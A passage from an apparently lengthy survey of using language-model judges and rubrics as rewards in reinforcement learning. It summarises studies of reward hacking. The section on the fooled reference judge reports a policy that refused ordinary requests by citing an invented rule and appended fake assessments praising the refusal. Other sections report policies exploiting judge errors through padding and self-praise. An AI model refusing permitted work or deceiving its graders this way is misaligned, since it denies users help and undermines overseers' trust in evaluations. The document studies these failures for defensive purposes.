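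| Checker, with three anchors for uniform groups | 53.9 |

The anchors did as well as the full tournament, and comparing traces worked better than scoring them one at a time. Comparing traces also saved computation, because the program no longer had to discard uniform groups and generate new ones to fill each batch. The number of traces per training step fell from 908 to 455. Each step took 27% less time with anchors and 41% less with full tournaments.

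These savings don't include the compute needed to run the judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters compared with the policy's 8 billion. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the judge's greater knowledge of mathematics. Using smaller judges, including one with 122 billion parameters, also gave substantially better results than using the checker alone, but these judges were still far larger than the policy.

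### When every candidate is bad

A tournament always has a winner, even if every candidate is worthless. If Kirgis and colleagues had entered their agents' rejected papers in a tournament, one paper would still have come first. Under the standard Elo rule, the winner of a match gains what the loser loses, so if every candidate starts at 1200, the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of their quality. A high rating only means that a candidate did well against the others.

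*Reasoning Arena* includes an example from training in which the judge compared two incorrect traces. The problem was to count the possible final scores on a ten-question quiz where the points for each question depend on whether the previous answer was right. The correct answer is 27. One trace gave 41 as an unsupported guess. The other generalised from small cases that *n* questions allow 2*n* scores, and answered 20. The judge preferred the second trace because it showed some reasoning and its answer was closer to 27. But its rule holds only up to three questions, since four questions allow nine scores instead of eight. If such a trace wins its group, training makes this faulty generalisation more probable.

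Zhou and colleagues see this as useful partial credit, and their results suggest it helps on average. The judge had the correct answer and could identify both traces as wrong. On a task without an answer key, it might miss that both are wrong, and its verdict "A is better" would be the same whether it did or not.

Adding a candidate of known quality to the comparisons can reveal that all the others are poor. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) has a language model compare generated hypotheses with the abstract of a real paper on the same question, and reports the difference in Elo ratings. Hypotheses that lose to the abstract nine times in ten end up about 380 points below it, which shows that even the best-ranked ones are poor by that standard. This works only if the model can recognise the abstract's scientific merit, because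 a model that prefers fluent writing can rank a worthless hypothesis above the published work.

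## Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that grades attempts in words or numbers. Unlike a reward model, it can write out its reasoning before it gives a score. It can check a proof line by line, redo a calculation and note a missing case. It can use a few dozen tokens on an attempt that is easy to grade and thousands on a hard one. A program can also run the judge several times on the same attempt and combine the verdicts, which doesn't help with a reward model that returns the same number every time.

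Developers can train a judge by reinforcement learning when they have labels to check its verdicts against. A verdict is a short answer, such as "A is better" or "7 out of 10", so a program can compare it with the label. This works even for tasks with no answer key, such as essay writing, once somebody has labelled the essays. The labels come from people, a checker or a stronger model, and the judge learns to agree with that source, even where the source is wrong.

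### Learning from a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, trained judges in three stages:

1. A strong open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasons at length about each response to a user's instruction and gives it a score from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 labelled examples.
2. A smaller model from the Qwen3 family learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the score.
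3. The smaller model writes its own reasoning and score, and GRPO rewards it for accuracy.

The reward in the last stage is

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the label, ŝ is the judge's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A malformed score earns −1. If the label is 7, a score of 6 earns 0.99, a score of 3 earns 0.80 and a score of 0 earns 0.40. In practice this stage mostly cured bad formatting. After imitation alone, 5–10% of the judge's outputs were unusable, for instance because the judge repeated itself endlessly, and reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%.

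For comparison, the researchers trained judges to give the score directly, without reasoning. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 new examples, using Krippendorff's α multiplied by 100. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 89.3, and a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8. The amount of reasoning made more difference. Judges trained on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 and 200 tokens instead of about 980, reached only 79.9 and 86.0, respectively.

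Whole-number scores are a coarse reward because many attempts at the same question may get a 7. The researchers therefore used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4.

### Judging any kind of request

What makes a response good depends on the request. A resignation letter needs tact, and an answer about chest pain needs to mention when to call an ambulance. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained at DeepSeek to write its own principles for each request. It then critiques the responses against those principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10.

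Principles help only if they are good. In a preliminary test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick the better response in difficult pairs. It was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. With Gemma-2-27B, the smaller model on which they built their judge, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. Filtering this way requires knowing the correct verdict, which is not available for a new request, so the judge has to learn to write good principles.

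The researchers first trained the model on sampled judgements, discarding those with the wrong verdict and cases that the model always judged correctly. For some cases they told the model the right verdict in advance, but it then sometimes skipped the analysis. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

The program can use more computation on a case by sampling several judgements and adding up their scores. If three judgements give two responses (7, 8), (9, 6) and (8, 6), the totals are 24 and 20, so the first response wins even though one judgement scored it lower. A separate reward model can also rate the judgements, so that only the better-rated half are counted. Average accuracy over the benchmarks was 67.9% with one sampled judgement, 71.0% with 32, and 72.8% with 32 filtered by the reward model, compared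 with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

These are useful gains, but reasoning did not make the judge better at everything. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick out correct answers to checkable problems, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with all 32 judgements and the filter, while a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same base model scored 66.7%. On another benchmark, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, judged worse than a smaller model that had only been through the first stage of the judge training. Liu and colleagues left training policies against their judge to future work, so the results show how well it ranks a fixed set of responses that did not come from a policy trained to get high scores from it.

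### Matching the judge to the policy

A judge trained on other models' responses may grade the policy's responses less accurately. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) address this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* with a method called RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). They first train a judge on responses sampled from the policy itself, with labels from a stronger model or a checker, and then train the policy on the judge's scores. The judge can grade one response or compare several, and it can use a reference answer if there is one.

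The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters to train policies with 1.7 billion. These policies did better than those trained with a reward model or a rule-based answer matcher, both in mathematics and on open-ended instructions. The gains were largest when the training problems had answers that rules check badly, such as long formulas. Training the judge on the policy's own responses worked better than training it on other responses or prompting the larger gpt-oss-120b to judge. The reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so the judge's larger size may explain some of its advantage over that model.

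Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the policy. This makes RLLM a good way to improve small models, but the developer of the strongest model available has no stronger one to use as a judge.

Another of their experiments shows how much damage a fairly accurate judge can do. The task was to decide whether an answer, often a complicated expression, was equivalent to the reference answer. They collected 168 cases on which a rule-based matcher and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people label them. A small model trained for this task agreed with the people in 82.7% of cases, and gpt-oss-120b in 95.2%. They then used each as the reward in training Qwen3-4B-Base:

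| Source of the reward | Agreement with people on the 168 cases | Policy's average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.3 |
| Rule-based matcher | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| Small trained model | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 31.8 |

Training against the small model made the policy worse than it had been before. Training against the matcher improved the policy slightly, although the matcher was wrong on nearly all of the 168 cases. Those cases understate the matcher's accuracy because they exclude every answer on which it agreed with o3. Even so, training against a judge that is right five times out of six on hard cases can evidently be worse than no training. The policy may have found answers that the small model wrongly accepts, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

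### Grading proofs, and grading the grades

Informal proofs are a good test for judges because they have no answer to match, but experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a judge for such proofs and trained a policy against it. They gathered 17,503 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

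The judge reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives one of these marks. Its reward in training was at first

R = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's mark and s′ is the judge's, provided the output had the right format. This rewards the mark but ignores the list of faults. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case, the judge gets full reward for awarding 0.5 and complaining about an algebra error that isn't there.

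To fix this, the mathematicians also marked the judge's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those marks to train a second judge to check whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the mark. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's mark, so a correct mark of 0.5 with an invented fault could earn a reward of 0 instead of 1. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first judge's marks were no less accurate. However, the second judge produced these quality scores, and the first judge was trained partly to raise them.

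The next step was to train a model to write proofs, using the judge's mark as the reward. Asked to check its own work, this model tended to declare a proof correct even when the separate judge easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment of the proof, and rewarded both:

R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned mark) × (quality of the assessment)

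A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A hopeless proof earns 0.24 if the model states that the proof fails and explains why, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A proof with a small gap earns 0.62 with an accurate assessment. This rewards honesty, but the model scores highest by finding and repairing the gap before answering. An assessment counts as accurate if it agrees with the judge's, so the model has no incentive to report a fault that the judge would miss.

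As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the judge needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling with a program that samples many analyses of a proof and has the second judge review those that report a fault. If the second judge confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The program discards the remaining cases or sends them to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with experts, but give no figure.

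Repeating the analysis makes the labels more reliable when a fault is merely easy to overlook. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding it, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But if the judge cannot recognise a certain kind of error at all, every analysis will miss it and the proof will get a 1, which trains the next judge to accept such proofs. The second judge cannot correct this because it reviews only analyses that report a fault. It therefore protects against invented faults but not against the missed ones that give a policy undeserved high marks.

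For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote and judged the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in all, then revised the best proofs to address the faults it had found. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates on which the best human score was 90.

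This is strong evidence that optimising against a judge can produce good informal proofs. The search did not use the experts' marks, and although the experts worked with the developers, markers have limited room for opinion on an olympiad proof. The company's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because its own judge marked the proofs. Contest problems also suit this method unusually well, because each one, unlike an open conjecture, is known to have a fairly short solution.

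### A judge that changes with the policy

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to get started. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to keep an evaluator ahead of its policy without any new human labels. Their "Judge" is a Bradley–Terry reward model that doesn't write out its reasoning, but evaluators that do write it out face the same problem. Once a policy does everything that a fixed evaluator can recognise as better, the policy can't learn anything more from that evaluator.

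J-Zero has three models. A Challenger writes tasks that the Solver finds difficult, the Solver trains to get high scores on them, and the reward model then updates before the next round. Training the reward model on its own verdicts would only reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer.
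- An answer built from subtasks should beat the Solver's direct answer. The Challenger splits the task into three to five parts, the Solver does each part, and the Challenger combines them.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses. In the first round, its judgments matched 87.9% of the Solver–Challenger labels but only 21.1% of the subtask labels. Training used equal numbers of each, so its judgments matched only about 55% of the labels overall, hardly better than chance. Agreement on the subtask labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%, while agreement on the Solver–Challenger labels fell to about 66%.

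Despite this poor start, updating the reward model helped. The table gives average scores for a policy based on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed reward model | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Updated reward model | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came without updating the reward model. The main benefit of updating it was that the policy was still improving after ten rounds, rather than levelling off after about three. The reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench pairs in which the better response has the plainer style also rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, which suggests that it became less swayed by polished style. When the policy was a small Llama model, J-Zero barely raised its score on open-ended tasks, from 17.0 to 17.3.

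The commenter on *Planning in LLMs* would ask where the improvement comes from. It comes partly from extra computation, since solving a task in pieces takes more work than answering directly, and partly from outside data. Chu and colleagues describe their method as using zero data, but they started from an existing reward model trained on a large collection of preferences.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

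Liu, Yu and colleagues built their judges to find out what happens when policies train against them. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's score as the reward. Then gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

The judges that did not reason failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy prevented it.

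With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when the researchers read the responses of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Across the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused ordinary requests by citing a rule it had made up, then added text that posed as an independent assessment and praised the refusal. gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and gave these responses high scores. The researchers rewrote its instructions several times, eventually targeting this trick specifically, but it still failed to detect it.

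The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. It scored only 39.1% on hard general prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by deceiving the judge. Policies based on the two Qwen models did less well.

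Further experiments varied the judge. Agreement is again with gpt-oss-120b:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Failed to reach high levels |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Fell back badly |
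| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high, through deception in the policy examined |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of responses doesn't predict how it will perform in training. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, yet policies trained with it collapsed. Reasoning alone didn't prevent decline either. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge held up longer than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but they also declined in the end.

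The study's results partly support the idea that a judge that reasons before scoring can resist the simple tricks that defeat a reward model. Policies needed much longer to find a trick that worked against the better reasoning judges, and the trick had to be elaborate. But they did find one, so reasoning does not make a judge safe to optimise against. The likeliest explanation is that the small judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and so acquired its weaknesses. A policy that fooled a small judge would then also fool gpt-oss-120b. This fits the finding that the imitation stage was essential, since judges trained without it made errors that gpt-oss-120b did not share.

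The study is limited by its small models, long training, and use of a single model to supply both the labels and the reference scores. The deception was also crude enough that anyone who read a few responses would have noticed it. Deception would be harder to notice in tasks where responses are difficult to check. A person can see at once that an essay is missing, but an expert would need hours to find one well-disguised gap in a proof.

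The results also cast some doubt on the gains that Aggarwal and colleagues and Chu and colleagues report on open-ended tasks, because language models graded the benchmarks, which include versions of Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that their policies cheated, and J-Zero scored below 7% on Arena-Hard, far from the deceptive policy's nearly 90%. But a judge's verdict is no longer enough to rule out cheating. RLLM's gains in mathematics are more secure because the problems have reference answers. DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results are also more secure, because mathematicians read the proofs.

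## Rubrics as a substitute for a win condition

A judge that gives one overall mark has to decide each time what the mark should depend on. A rubric sets this in advance by listing weighted criteria for one task, so the judge only decides which criteria an attempt meets. For example, "Give good advice about this fever" is too vague to check, but a judge can check whether an answer explains when to call a doctor.

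### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and a doctor writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | 5 |
| Explains how to keep the child hydrated | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, turn the judge's marks into a reward with this formula:

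R = [Σ (w × g, over positive weights) + Σ (|w| × (1 − g), over negative weights)] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The weights here add up to 14, ignoring the sign. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fault earns (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 12/14, or 0.86. One that meets all three but recommends aspirin earns (5 + 3 + 2)/14 = 10/14, or 0.71.

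The formula lets strengths make up for a serious fault. A short answer that only lists the warning signs earns 9/14, or 0.64, less than the answer that recommends aspirin. A weight of −6 for the fault would reverse that order, so rubric writers have to think about which combinations of strengths and faults should score higher.

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. It subtracts the points for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so the two answers above would get 8/10 and 6/10. Both formulas rank the answers to any one question in the same order, and GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, would train the policy identically on either. But the scores aren't comparable. An empty answer earns 4/14 under the first formula for not recommending aspirin, and 0 under HealthBench's. When Mahmoud and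 colleagues scored the same untrained model on HealthBench both ways, it got 0.47 under the first formula and 0.21 under HealthBench's.

### Who writes the criteria

Doctors' time is expensive, so language models write most training rubrics. A model can write the criteria from the question alone, or it can also use a reference answer to list the facts a good answer should contain. Unlike VeriFree, which rewards the probability of the reference text, a rubric based on a reference answer gives credit for the same facts in any wording. But an equally good answer that takes a different approach can still lose points.

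Model-written rubrics vary in quality. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether rubrics give the better of two responses a higher score. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the question alone favored the better response an average of 70.1% of the time across nine sets of comparisons, but only 53.7% on one set of reasoning questions, where guessing would give 50%. Three smaller models trained specifically to write rubrics averaged 63.9% to 68.5%.

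*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores directly as the training reward, and other groups have since applied the idea to medicine, science, writing and instruction following. The gains can be large. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions with model-written rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316. The training did not use HealthBench's own rubrics, which doctors wrote, so the improvement carried over to criteria the model had not been trained on.

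A high rubric score can be undeserved because the judge marked a criterion wrongly or because the rubric omits something that matters. A judge might give full credit for "the warning signs" to an answer that mentions only one. The fever rubric has no criterion about doses, so an answer that gives a dangerous dose of paracetamol could earn full marks even from a perfect judge.

### When the judge marks wrongly

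Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two problems. They trained the policy on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the policy's responses against the same rubrics. Only the markers differed, so any gap between the judge's score and the panel's had to come from the marking.

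Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of each. The panel is a stronger reference than GPT-4o-mini, but it isn't ground truth. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, the panel's members matched the experts about as well as gpt-oss-120b did.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit from its judge. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

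| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. This share rose by a similar amount when the researchers repeated the run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, so the rise wasn't specific to small models.

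The share of wrong credits may have risen partly because the policy stopped improving. Once that happens, few of its new credits can be correct, so the share of wrong ones goes up even if the policy is not getting better at exploiting the judge's errors. HealthBench scores provide separate evidence of harm. When the policy was trained against the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above where it started. With the strong judge, the score at step 450 was 0.316.

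The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. It might list two symptoms when the criterion asked for three.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. A response might advise against a drug without giving the reason that the criterion required.
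- In 29%, the match was too loose. One criterion required the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and a judge making this kind of error might accept any remark about blood changes in pregnancy.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. Clearer instructions may not help much, since the judges' prompt already included the instruction to count a criterion with several parts only if the response meets all of them. Splitting such criteria into separate ones should remove many errors of the first kind.

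### A warning signal without a panel

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Show the policy a question together with its rubric, and sample ten responses.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses when it can see the rubric.
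3. Do the same for the same responses when it sees only the question.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over 300 questions.

If the two averages are −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, the gap is −0.30. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's responses with and without the rubric. A gap of zero would mean that the policy already writes the same way without the rubric as with it.

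This is a good target because a model can often follow a rubric it can see. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when the model's prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing, though the benefit in these runs would have been modest. For the three sizes of policy trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping where the judge's reward was highest lost 0.45–1.81% of the panel's peak score, compared with at most 0.13% when stopping by the gap.

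The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. With the strong judges, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, although by then the responses had become worse in ways the rubrics hardly covered.

### When the rubric omits what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what the rubrics had missed by having the panel models compare responses to 500 medical questions from the untrained policy and the policy trained with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when it didn't.

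They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics covered what to include much more than what to avoid. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. This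 explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers didn't retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

The judges without the rubric were not quite neutral either, because they were instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A longer answer usually contains more false claims even if the proportion of false claims stays the same, and that proportion hardly changed as responses met more of the rubric. So the low marks for factual correctness partly reflect length. A different prompt, or human readers, might have judged the long answers less harshly. But an overall drop of one point, in the same direction for all three models, is too large to dismiss.

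The stronger judge also reduced this problem. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, overall quality in the medical run fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In the science run, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The same comparison casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains. On HealthBench conversations, the trained policy's rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but its overall rating without the rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. In the doctors' rubrics, 22.5% of the weight was on errors and unwanted content, more than in the model-written ones, but a policy could evidently still gain points without giving better answers overall.

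### Studying and reducing marking errors

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time. Their testbed, CHERRL, is only for studying marking errors and does not correct them. The reward is the score from an ordinary rubric judge, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a set format or praise for the response itself. The researchers can then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

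They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 out of 100. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The policy seemed to find a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already appeared often in good responses. On HealthBench, the policy began exploiting blessings around step 68 and particular words around step 91. Early in training, these features were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and the policy began exploiting it only around step 460. This suggests that biases toward features that look like part of a good answer are the most dangerous, although six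 runs with one small model can't establish this.

The researchers also built an agent that estimates when the exploitation began by reading the training logs, without access to the ordinary score. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a habit such as self-praise is easier to notice when early and late responses are side by side.

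*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step to try to make marking errors harder to exploit. With a fixed rubric, a trick that fools the judge on one criterion earns the same reward at every step. The judge scores all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses still lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the response that relies on one criterion and 1 point for the other. The noisier reward should make a model slower to learn tricks aimed at single criteria. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that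 it explains their results.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, was the reference. The tests were HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, and their rubrics were not used in training. This table gives averages for an 8-billion-parameter policy late in training. Over-crediting is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude rejected.

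| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard score | Over-crediting | ResearchQA score | Over-crediting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

The improvement is clear on ResearchQA and small on HealthBench-Hard, with only one run per setting. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result on HealthBench-Hard than removing none. When several criteria cover the same thing and one is removed, the others still reward the same trick. Removing similar criteria together helped further at every model size.

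Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the policy's best point. Without dropout, the policy had reached 31.2 on HealthBench-Hard and 67.5 on ResearchQA earlier in training, so stopping at the right moment would have worked better than continuing with dropout. But a developer needs a trusted reference score, or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, to know when to stop. Dropout also can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

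### Finding what the rubric omits

*Rubric Armor* looks for missing or vague criteria before training starts. One model writes a bad response that still meets every criterion. If a judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

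In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris, so a response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checked the location.

Revising Gemini's rubrics this way raised their accuracy at picking the better response from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

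Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best alternative. Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether the policies exploited the rubrics. The gains remained after adjusting for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that the policies padded their responses less. The method relies on a model to confirm each defect, so the rubric will omit any defect that model can't recognise.

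*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete list of criteria by training a critic to read each response and name the one thing most likely to be wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that would crash a program. A validator separate from the critic and the policy then checks that point. If the failure is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise, the scores are reversed. A response with no faults passes every possible criterion, so its lowest mark is 1, and a good critic can find the lowest mark without checking the rest.

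In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training with a check of every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks, while training with a reward model reached 72.3%. The same fact-checking system provided the training signal and the final scores, so its errors could have inflated the results of both fact-checking methods. In programming, where nobody can list every test, RLAC raised one model's average benchmark score from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on a fixed set of tests.

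The critic has to keep learning along with the policy. With a frozen critic, a smaller policy learned to avoid objections by stating fewer facts, and its average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. When the critic kept learning, the average rose to 21.6.

RLAC therefore addresses omissions, but only where a validator can check the failures the critic identifies. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training. A validator can check a date against Wikipedia or find a bug by running the program. For a gap in an informal proof or a weakness in a research plan, the validator would usually have to be another judge, which would make its own grading errors.

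## Optimisation pressure and the gap between score and quality

In several of the experiments on judges and rubrics, the training score kept rising after response quality had peaked. How soon this happens depends on the evaluator's errors and on the optimisation pressure, which is how far selection or training moves the attempts away from the starting policy. KL divergence is the usual measure of this pressure.

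### The KL divergence of best-of-n

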